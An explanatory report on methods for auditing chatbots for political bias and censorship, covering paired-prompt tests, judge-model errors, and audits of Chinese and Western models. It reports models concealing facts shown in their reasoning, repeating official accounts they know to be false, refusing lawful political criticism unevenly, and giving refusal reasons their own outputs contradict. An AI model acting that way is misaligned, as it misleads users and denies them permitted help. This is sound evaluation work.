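The even-handedness score compares the two answers in a pair. Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, has the judge decide whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or both are similarly helpful. The judge compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least about 50%. The opposing perspectives score rates how much each answer hedges or acknowledges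 counterarguments. The refusal score measures whether each answer does what the user asked. Without the refusal score, a model that refuses both requests in a pair could pass as even-handed.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5 (corrected from 28%), 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused the most requests (9%), compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

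Anthropic describes the top four as similar, which seems right. There are nine pairs per topic, and if the correlation within a topic is 0.3, the 1,350 pairs carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. A score of 95% then has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Claude, Grok and Llama also ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic lists several other limits. The test covers mainly US politics and only single answers to short prompts, so it misses anything that develops over a conversation. Every topic has the same weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. Scores might also change with a different judge or another run.

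The even-handedness score also doesn't show which way a model leans. It counts how often the judge preferred neither answer, so a model that scores 90% could favor the left in all the remaining pairs or split them evenly between left and right. The refusal score has the same problem because it averages over both sides. An auditor needs the verdicts on individual pairs, which outsiders can get by rerunning the test, since Anthropic published its prompts and its instructions to the judge.

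Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) applies the test to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Without a system prompt, the model scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something. Routine updates to the evaluation have shifted the results for earlier models, so the 98.3% is not strictly comparable with the figures from 2025. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to distinguish one good model from another.

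### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, describes a test that doesn't compare answers in pairs. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. For example, a charged liberal question about the US border with Mexico calls the border's militarization racist, and the conservative version calls migration an invasion. Just over half of the prompts concern policy, and the rest concern cultural questions or ask for opinions, according to *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*.

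The judge, GPT-5 thinking, gave each answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), based on five kinds of bias:

- user invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
- user escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's slant
- personal political expression: presenting opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage: emphasizing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
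- political refusals: declining to engage without a valid reason

Scoring each answer separately can catch a fault that comparing pairs misses. A chatbot that stokes the political anger of left-wing and right-wing users alike could score well on even-handedness but would score badly on escalation. But the scores depend on the judge's standard for an objective answer, and OpenAI supplied that standard, the judge and all the models tested.

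Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, did not score zero. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones, usually because they gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's language. Charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones. This could be a real asymmetry in the models, or the liberal prompts could have been more extreme. Independent ratings of how heated each prompt is would help distinguish these explanations.

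OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If 1% of questions were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of answers to political questions were biased. At a billion answers a day, the same overall rate would mean 100,000 biased answers.

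The test leaves out answers that rely on web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a big omission for political questions, since a chatbot needs search for anything recent. OpenAI's own researchers thought the public probably sees more bias in the models than the company measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

### Equal help, position and perceived slant

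Anthropic's test mainly measures whether a model helps users on both sides equally. Other tests measure what position the model takes when pressed for its own, or how slanted people find its answers. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

To measure a model's political position, researchers often use questions that politicians or voters have already answered. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that asked chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, the questionnaires that match voters with candidates. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones and placed models and parties on the same political map. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models pose as US voters and answer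 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 real voters. Every model came out on the Democratic side, but the same models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges, so the result depends heavily on the comparison group.

Such positions also shift with the wording of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight open-weight models in 300 configurations on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. Most models' average position was on the libertarian left, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the results. A single run is therefore weak evidence. It is also unclear how much a model's position affects ordinary use. One participant in the discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that forcing a model to agree or disagree reveals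 its latent tendencies, while users are affected by how well the model compensates for them. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no significant relationship between models' ideological positions and their errors in a classification task.

The largest study of perceived slant, by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, producing 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Instructing the models to take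 a neutral stance made their answers more ambivalent, and respondents then saw them as more neutral.

Because Democrats and Republicans agreed, it is less likely that the raters were only reporting their own politics. But a response can seem slanted and still be accurate. In an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall raised the possibility that people will perceive even a plain statement of facts as biased.

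A model can help users argue either side of a political question equally well and still favor one side when pressed for its own view. When users request one essay for abolishing the electoral college and another against it, the model only has to write two good essays. If a user asks whether the United States *should* abolish it, the model has to decide which arguments to include and whether to endorse a position, and its skill at writing either essay does not determine those decisions.

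The Washington Post tested something close to this second case in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked models the questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and limited each answer to 30 words. He classified by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each model. The table shows them alongside the scores from Anthropic's test, which used earlier versions of the models.

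| Model family | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in Schaul's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 7% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok | 96% (4) | 40% (4.3) |
| Claude | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| GPT | 89% (5) | 80% (5.5) |

Gemini, Grok and Claude are within 2 points of one another on equal help but far apart on one-sidedness. Some of this may reflect changes between versions. With only about 30 questions, Claude's 43% also has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, assuming the questions are representative of political questions in general, so its difference from Grok could be due to chance. The difference between Gemini and GPT is much too large to be chance.

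Anthropic's spokesman objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. The word limit probably exaggerates one-sidedness but does not force it, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini, and OpenAI could not replicate the findings about its model. Schaul checked for consistency by asking every question five times, and an AI classifier that agreed with the hand coding in 98% of cases found that the shares stayed fairly stable. The Post published its code, so others can check the disputed results. However, it tested the models through an API with its own short system prompt, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

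A much larger test in Sweden had different results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, in 77 kinds of task. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced texts, and only Grok deviated strongly, on migration, crime and gender.

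GPT was the most slanted model in one test and notably neutral in the other, though the tests were only a few months apart. Different model versions and longer texts may explain part of this. The baseline probably matters too, because a centrist position in Sweden, on health insurance for example, can be well to the left in the United States.

### Errors of the judge model

A judge model can introduce bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes the known problems: the order of answers in a comparison affects the verdict, and judges favor text that they wrote or that resembles their own. Order matters especially in a political test. If the left-leaning answer always comes first and the judge tends to favor the first answer, the audit will find a left-wing bias in a balanced model.

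More runs with the same judge do not remove such errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with other judges only 76%, and the preference for the first answer remained after averaging over repeated trials.

Anthropic checked its judge against others. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. This sounds better than it is, because most pairs were even-handed and two judges who nearly always give the same verdict will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

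kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for the two judges. Together with 92% observed agreement, this implies that they would agree about 82% of the time by chance, so they achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. Agreement also measures consistency, not accuracy. Two models that learned from similar text and share a political lean can agree on a wrong verdict, even if they come from different companies.

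The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two judges, Claude and GPT-5, on 250 prompts. They differed most over Llama 4, and a manual review traced the gap to two situations. In one, an answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, for instance because it only noted that the issue is complex. In the other, both answers in a pair were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs even-handed when Claude did not. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how much weight a judge gives to substance relative to tone. Claude's ratings seem closer to the published criteria, which include evidence and persuasiveness, but an auditor who cares mainly about respectful treatment could reasonably prefer GPT-5's.

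The Claude judge ranked Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Claude, which is evidence against a large bias in Claude's favor but does not rule out one of a few points.

The standard remedies are to use several judges, swap the order of the answers and calibrate the judges against human judgments. The judges should come from different companies, preferably ones whose models are not in the test. Each judge scores every pair twice, once in each order, and the auditor counts a preference only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. Verdicts that flip become ties, which makes the test less sensitive, so the auditor should report how many flipped. Anthropic's published description does not mention swapping the order.

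Calibration against human ratings can show that even a panel of model judges is only moderately accurate. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three judge models and three people rated the political stance of 100 answers. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the people's, so the human ratings accounted for about 39% of the variation in the models' ratings. The researchers had deliberately chosen the condition in which the judges agreed least.

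Comparing a judge model with people can also make the judge look better than it is. Researchers often combine several human ratings into one label, then check whether the judge agrees with that label as well as people agree with each other. This gives the judge an advantage, because the combined label is less erratic than any one person's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) used a matched comparison instead, and human raters did better overall than the judge models on all three benchmarks in the paper.

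With enough human ratings, the auditor can correct the judge's figures. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the pairs that people consider uneven and, by mistake, a share f of the pairs they consider even. Then

true rate of uneven pairs = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge flags 8% of all pairs, with s = 70% and f = 3%, the corrected rate is about 7.5%. If f is 6% instead, the corrected rate is only about 3%. The auditor therefore needs a precise estimate of f, and estimating a value near 3% to within 1 point takes about 1,100 pairs that human raters have judged even. The auditor should also estimate the error rates separately for pairs where the left-leaning answer is better and pairs where the right-leaning answer is better, because a judge with a political lean tends to miss more of one kind.

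### When the facts favor one side

Paired-prompt tests treat both sides as deserving equal help, even when the evidence strongly favors one. The Decoder objects that on some topics in the Post's test, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focus on accuracy appeared biased because the facts on a contested issue favored one side. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favor. A both-sides standard would rate its answer the best, which many people would find absurd.

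The problem also affects Anthropic's test, where some prompts ask what research supports a position. If one side has ten good studies and the other has two weak ones, an honest model will give unequal answers, and the judge may mark it down for unequal evidence. A model that pads the weaker side could score higher. The judge is also supposed to consider accuracy, which reduces the incentive to pad but probably does not remove it.

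One reply is to test mainly questions of values, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. Hall told Schaul that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. This is a good defense of the results on questions like the death penalty, but it doesn't cover disputes about facts, such as whether an election was stolen, where accusations of bias can be fiercest. OpenAI handles the problem by counting one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. That rule requires a judgment about which viewpoints are legitimate, which OpenAI makes itself in its test.

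Defenders of paired prompts can also argue that a model does not endorse a weak position by writing the best available case for it at a user's request, and that it can point out factual errors to both users by the same standard. This argument works well for essays and speeches but not for direct questions, where the user wants to know what is true. Even on pure questions of value, balance has critics. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a neutral stance could inadvertently reinforce the status quo, and that there is "no clean solution".

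Where possible, the most convincing reply is to make the facts equal by design. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and changes the countries involved, so differences in the facts cannot explain differences in the legal analysis. Control pairs show how much the answers vary for other reasons. Two Qwen3.5 models from China had the largest gaps between real and control pairs. They rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of real pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially lowered both Qwen models' bias scores, so much of their apparent bias lay in whether they accepted the scenario rather than in how they analyzed it.

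## Testing a language model for censorship

Unlike a test for political bias, which compares two answers with each other, a test for censorship has to compare a model's answer with the one it would have given without the restriction, which the auditor never sees. This is easy when the model openly refuses. But a fluent answer may leave out the main facts or repeat a government's account of them. A model can also answer badly just because its training text contained little about the subject.

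### Refusal, omission, official framing and ignorance

| Behavior | What the auditor sees | How to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | An open refusal, an error message or a blank reply | Count the cases, and resend failed requests to exclude technical faults |
| Omission | A fluent answer without the key facts | Score the answer against a list of facts |
| Official framing | A fluent answer that repeats a government's account or denies established facts | Ask about a similar event in another country and compare the slant |
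| Ignorance | A vague or wrong answer | Repeat the question many times and in other languages, and see whether the right answer ever appears |

Omission and official framing are both soft censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) measures omission using over 1,500 facts for 90 questions on subjects that Chinese models tend to censor. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the facts include candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. A judge model marks whether an answer mentions, omits or contradicts each fact. The facts came from the answers of an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the test cannot detect the omission of anything those answers left out.

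The same study asked each question ten times. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually gave false answers about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang but occasionally gave correct ones, so ignorance cannot explain the false ones. A model that never gives the correct answer in repeated runs may still know it. If a model mentions a suppressed fact in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and 30 runs will miss it about 4% of the time. The study's error rates are also a poor guide to typical use, because the researchers picked the questions on which Qwen3 did worst.

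*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tests for official framing by pairing questions about China with questions about similar Western events, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings of 1970, in which US troops killed four students. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party talking points and denial of established facts). A Qwen model from April 2025 refused 4 of 16 Chinese-language questions, and its other answers averaged 4.83. Two Qwen models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5.00. All the models scored about 1 on the Western events.

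An auditor who counted only refusals would have given the newer Qwen models a perfect result. The drop from four refusals to none is weak evidence of a trend. The scores come from a single judge model, and Frank found that such judges flag political evasion two to three times as often as people do. But an error of that size can hardly explain the gap between scores near 5 for China and near 1 for the West.

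### The audit of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before its answer, and users can read both. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for material that appeared in the reasoning but not the answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that China's authorities have suppressed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 harmless topics, such as global warming and the Turing Award.

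Only 12 of the 646 prompts (1.9%) led to a hard refusal. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank reply. In another 72 cases (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none of them. Many of these prompts criticized the government or its leaders or called for collective action.

Neither problem occurred with the 20 harmless topics, but that is a small comparison group. Even if R1 dropped the subject on 11% of harmless topics too, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases among 20. Keywords are also a crude measure, because an answer that paraphrases the topic counts as suppression, but one that repeats the keyword and then praises the government does not.

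To look for substitution, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have written. On prompts about specific events, R1's real answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "fact" (missing on 58 topics) and "transparency" (52). On broader issues, R1's real answers used "innovation" more often than V3's on 49 topics and less often on 17. The researchers think this may be propaganda, because "innovation" is among the most common words in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

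This second comparison is much less convincing than the 72 answers that dropped the subject. "Innovation" is common in writing that isn't propaganda. The word most often missing from R1's answers was the Chinese for "review" or "comment", and "suggestion" and "improve" were also high on the list for specific events. V3 would use these words if it took the reasoning for a draft that somebody wanted reviewed, so part of the difference may come from the method, and V3 may also censor.

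If a model's reasoning covers a protest but its answer is about something else, the model clearly had the information available. But the comparison misses censorship that also affects the reasoning. About a quarter of the prompts on historical issues triggered censorship, yet R1's actual answers on history stayed close to V3's. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may already have strayed from the question, in which case V3's answer would have strayed with it.

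The method also doesn't work on the many commercial models whose providers hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Even visible reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model can write that it must respect local law when no such instruction exists, or fail to mention a restriction built in by its training. A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

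### The Oversight Board's ten models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how models treat criticism of different governments. The board's experts review Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds the board through an independent trust. In March 2026, the board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The test covered five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

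The board used seven prompt templates, all in English. Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for instance on whether to support a leader, and two asked for a justification of violence or a limerick depicting it. The board filled each template with four targets per jurisdiction, such as the president or the ruling party, and sent every prompt five times. It queried the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the services' content filters switched off. The board counted a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral as a refusal, so the results include some soft censorship.

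For flyers and limericks, the models refused 34% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of requests about freer ones. The averages hide large differences between models, as the figures for eight of them show:

| Model | Refusals, freer jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
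| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest gap here, although it scored 94% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, which mainly covers US politics. A good result on one country's parties evidently doesn't carry over to criticism of foreign governments.

The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide probably in large part because the board's thousands of answers cover only ten jurisdictions. The gap appeared only for critical material. For both groups of jurisdictions, the models refused 41% of opinion requests and over 90% of requests involving violence.

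### What the gap shows about cause

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be the training text, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture, but its data make some explanations less likely.

Models may be applying the censorship laws of the country in question, but those laws alone can't account for this pattern. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the King of Thailand, it mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan, although the board chose Turkey because it enforces such laws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 48% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has robust protection for free speech, compared with 8% for the other four freer jurisdictions.

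Models' explanations for their refusals are also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, saying it could not criticize any specific political leader. It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. These outputs are enough to refute the reason it gave, although outputs alone can't reveal why a model actually refused.

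A more charitable explanation for the refusals is protesters' safety. The board's prompt said that the protest was taking place in the jurisdiction itself, where handing out the flyer could lead to arrest. The board sent its queries from Australia, but a model behind an API normally has no information about where a query comes from. The board argues that the models spread foreign restrictions to free countries, and gives the example of people in Brisbane protesting against events in China. Asking for the same flyer for a protest in Brisbane would help to show whether the refusals protect protesters or a government. The limericks, which mention no protest, are a partial check, and most models refused them less often than the flyers.

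Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Four models from Chinese developers refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the fictional place. For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

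Because the requests were otherwise identical, the setting must have caused the difference in refusals, but the experiment does not show how the models came to react to it. Chinese regulation is an obvious possible cause, since it requires chatbot providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. It is unlikely to directly explain, however, why four American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign country. Training text that associates Chinese protests with danger, or general caution about users who might face arrest, would better explain those refusals.

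The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to mobilize other people, compared with 33% of requests only to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in *support* of the government. This resembles the pattern of censorship that Liu and colleagues describe on Chinese social media, which targets collective action more than criticism. Concern for users' safety explains the pattern less well, though organizers of an unauthorized rally in China can get into trouble even if the rally supports the government.

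### Separating censorship from safety refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, including some political ones, such as a request for help intimidating voters. Researchers can test for censorship by removing the political element from a request and measuring how the refusal rate changes.

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for censorship, starting with 3,600 explicit political prompts. Half came from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in various countries, and half from prompts about subjects sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked, "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" Since this neutral question asks for nothing harmful, they counted any refusal that remained as censorship.

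Full refusals became rarer in all seven models. The rate fell from 32% to 1% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 39% to 5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, from 37% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 12% for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest remaining rate, 27%, but that rate covers only 13% of its replies to the neutral questions, because the other 87% were irrelevant or nonsensical.

The drop doesn't measure political censorship, because the neutral question removes the harmful request along with the political intent. A model that refused only dangerous requests, regardless of politics, would show the same drop. The remaining refusals are more informative, but they may understate the problem, since a model can answer questions about Tibet badly without refusing them. Partial refusals for Llama 3.3 70B also rose from 9% to 20%, so it answered less fully than its 1% rate of full refusals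 suggests.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to remove the political element without removing the harm. Yadav and colleagues erased the concept of politics from the internal representations of two small models without changing the prompts. Refusals fell from 63% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo 7B. This suggests that politics itself triggered many refusals, but the procedure can also damage a model. LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, stopped working altogether when they applied the procedure to it.

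An auditor with only outputs can start from harmless requests and change one thing at a time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without asking for help organizing anyone. Safety is a poor explanation for refusing lawful criticism. The models were also not just reacting to the language of organizing, because requests that involved organizing people raised refusals by only 8 percentage points for apolitical activities, compared with 27 for political ones. They had not confused criticism with mobilization either. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that never refused this task correctly labeled 95% of the criticism as non-mobilizing.

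The auditor can also vary how provocative a question is. Frank wrote versions at four levels, from neutral to provocative. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only the two most provocative versions, as a safety rule might require. Chinese models refused even the plain question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. A refusal that depends on the topic rather than the tone is a fairly good sign of censorship, if the model answers equally plain questions about massacres elsewhere.

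### Comparing tasks, languages and developers

The censorship rate depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek-R1 openly refused 1.9% of the Chinese-language requests for comment in one audit and 30% of the English requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions in another. The audits used different versions of the model, but most of the difference probably comes from what the auditors asked for and what they counted as a refusal.

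The language of a prompt affects both the form and the amount of censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the difference in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank by 42 points, partly because the models more often deflected the request, for example by recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated how open the models were in Chinese. Testing in two languages can also help rule out ignorance as the reason for a refusal. GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions about China but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese.

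Comparisons between developers' countries are less reliable, because an audit usually includes only a few models from each. Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests with equally severe non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between four Chinese and four American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when the researchers tried every way of labeling four of the eight models as Chinese, 24% of the labelings gave an increase at least as large. Leaving out two of the American models eliminated the increase.

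Small sets of prompts are just as risky. Frank first screened 46 models with 8 questions about China and 8 parallel ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor the Chinese subjects 88 points more often, while Baidu's ERNIE seemed to censor the parallel subjects 50 points more often. With 32 questions of each kind, Kimi's gap shrank to 9 points, and ERNIE's reversed, with the Chinese subjects censored 74 points more often. Nearly all the Western models were within 10 points of equal treatment. The main exception was Amazon's Nova, at 38 points. The American models' refusals in the other experiment are consistent with this, because Frank mostly asked for information, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political action.

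### Downloaded weights and hosted services

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can send the same prompts to the hosted service and to a copy running on their own hardware without the provider's filters or system prompt. Censorship that appears in both is probably trained into the weights. If it appears only in the hosted service, the provider has probably added a filter or an instruction.

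The Oversight Board's results for DeepSeek come close to the first half of this test. The board ran DeepSeek's published models on Google's cloud with the filters off, so the models' much higher refusal rates for restrictive jurisdictions probably come from the weights. Every company that builds on the downloaded model inherits this behavior, while a filter on DeepSeek's servers affects only DeepSeek's service. The "Content Exists Risk" errors in the 2025 audit look more like the output of a filter, because they came with no reasoning or answer.

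The comparison works only if both copies are the same version with the same settings. Qiu and colleagues note that an earlier study found much more censorship in downloadable models derived from R1 than they found in the hosted R1. But the derived models are different models, so this doesn't show that hosting reduces censorship. Several hosted Qwen models returned too many errors for Frank to use, which could be due to a filter or an unreliable connection. Outsiders can't make the comparison at all for closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because they can't download the weights.

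### Subjects that nobody listed

All these audits began with a list of sensitive subjects, so they tested only subjects that somebody already suspected. China's censorship is unusually well documented, which is one reason so many tests concern China. A model that avoided discussing a mining company's pollution record or a scandal in a small country would do well on all of these audits.

Auditors can partly automate the search. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that starts from a few sensitive subjects, prompts the model to name more, checks which of these the model refuses to help with, and uses those as new starting points. The program can reach subjects the auditor would not have considered. But it looks for refusals, so it would miss the newer Qwen models' answering every question with the official account. It also relies on the model to name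 the subjects, and may never reach one unconnected to the rest.

Auditors can also draw subjects at random from an encyclopedia or a news archive, whether or not they seem sensitive. They ask several models from different countries about each subject and check by hand where one model refuses or leaves out facts that the others include. This can expose soft censorship on subjects nobody suspected, but not an omission that all the models share. Like random sampling of queries, it will also usually miss a rare subject unless the sample is very large.

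## Testing a ranking system for bias and hidden suppression

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times from fresh accounts. A social media feed is harder to test because nobody can submit the same request twice. The ranking depends on whom a user follows and what they have clicked, watched and replied to, so two people who open the app at the same moment see different posts. The pool of posts also changes from minute to minute. Users' behavior feeds back into the ranking as well. Someone who watches one video about immigration to the end will probably get more of them, and any accounts they follow as a result will change their later feeds.

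Raw exposure is also hard to interpret. If 60% of the political posts in a user's feed come from one party, the ranking may favor that party, or the user may follow more of its politicians. The auditor needs to estimate what the same user would have seen under a different ranking.

### Amplification and reference feeds

The usual measure is amplification:

amplification = exposure in the ranked feed / exposure in a reference feed

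A value of 1.5 means a group's posts get 50% more exposure than in the reference feed, and a value below 1 means the ranking demotes them. If two parties have different amplification, the ranking favors one of them relative to that reference.

An auditor can reach opposite verdicts about the same ranked feed by comparing it with different references. For example, the auditor might count each of two parties' posts per 1,000 posts in the ranked feed, then compare those counts with a chronological feed of the accounts that users follow or with a random sample of everything published that day.

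| | Left party | Right party |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per 1,000 in the ranked feed | 120 | 90 |
| Posts per 1,000 in the chronological feed | 100 | 60 |
| Posts per 1,000 in the random sample | 60 | 75 |
| Amplification relative to the chronological feed | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Amplification relative to the random sample | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The ranking favors the right relative to the chronological feed and the left relative to the random sample. This can happen if the left party's accounts have more followers while the right party's supporters post more. Neither reference is neutral, because a chronological feed favors accounts that post often and a random sample gives a spammer's post as much weight as a national newspaper's.

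### Four audit designs

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | How recommendations differ between accounts whose behavior the auditor controls | Scripts don't behave like people, and the platform may detect them |
| Feeds donated through a browser extension | What real users saw, compared with a reference feed | Volunteers may be unusual, and a difference doesn't reveal its cause |
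| Random assignment to a ranked or chronological feed | How the ranking as a whole changes what people see, think and do | It doesn't isolate the part of the ranking responsible |
| Re-ordered feeds | How moving certain posts up or down affects users | It reveals little about the platform's own ranking |

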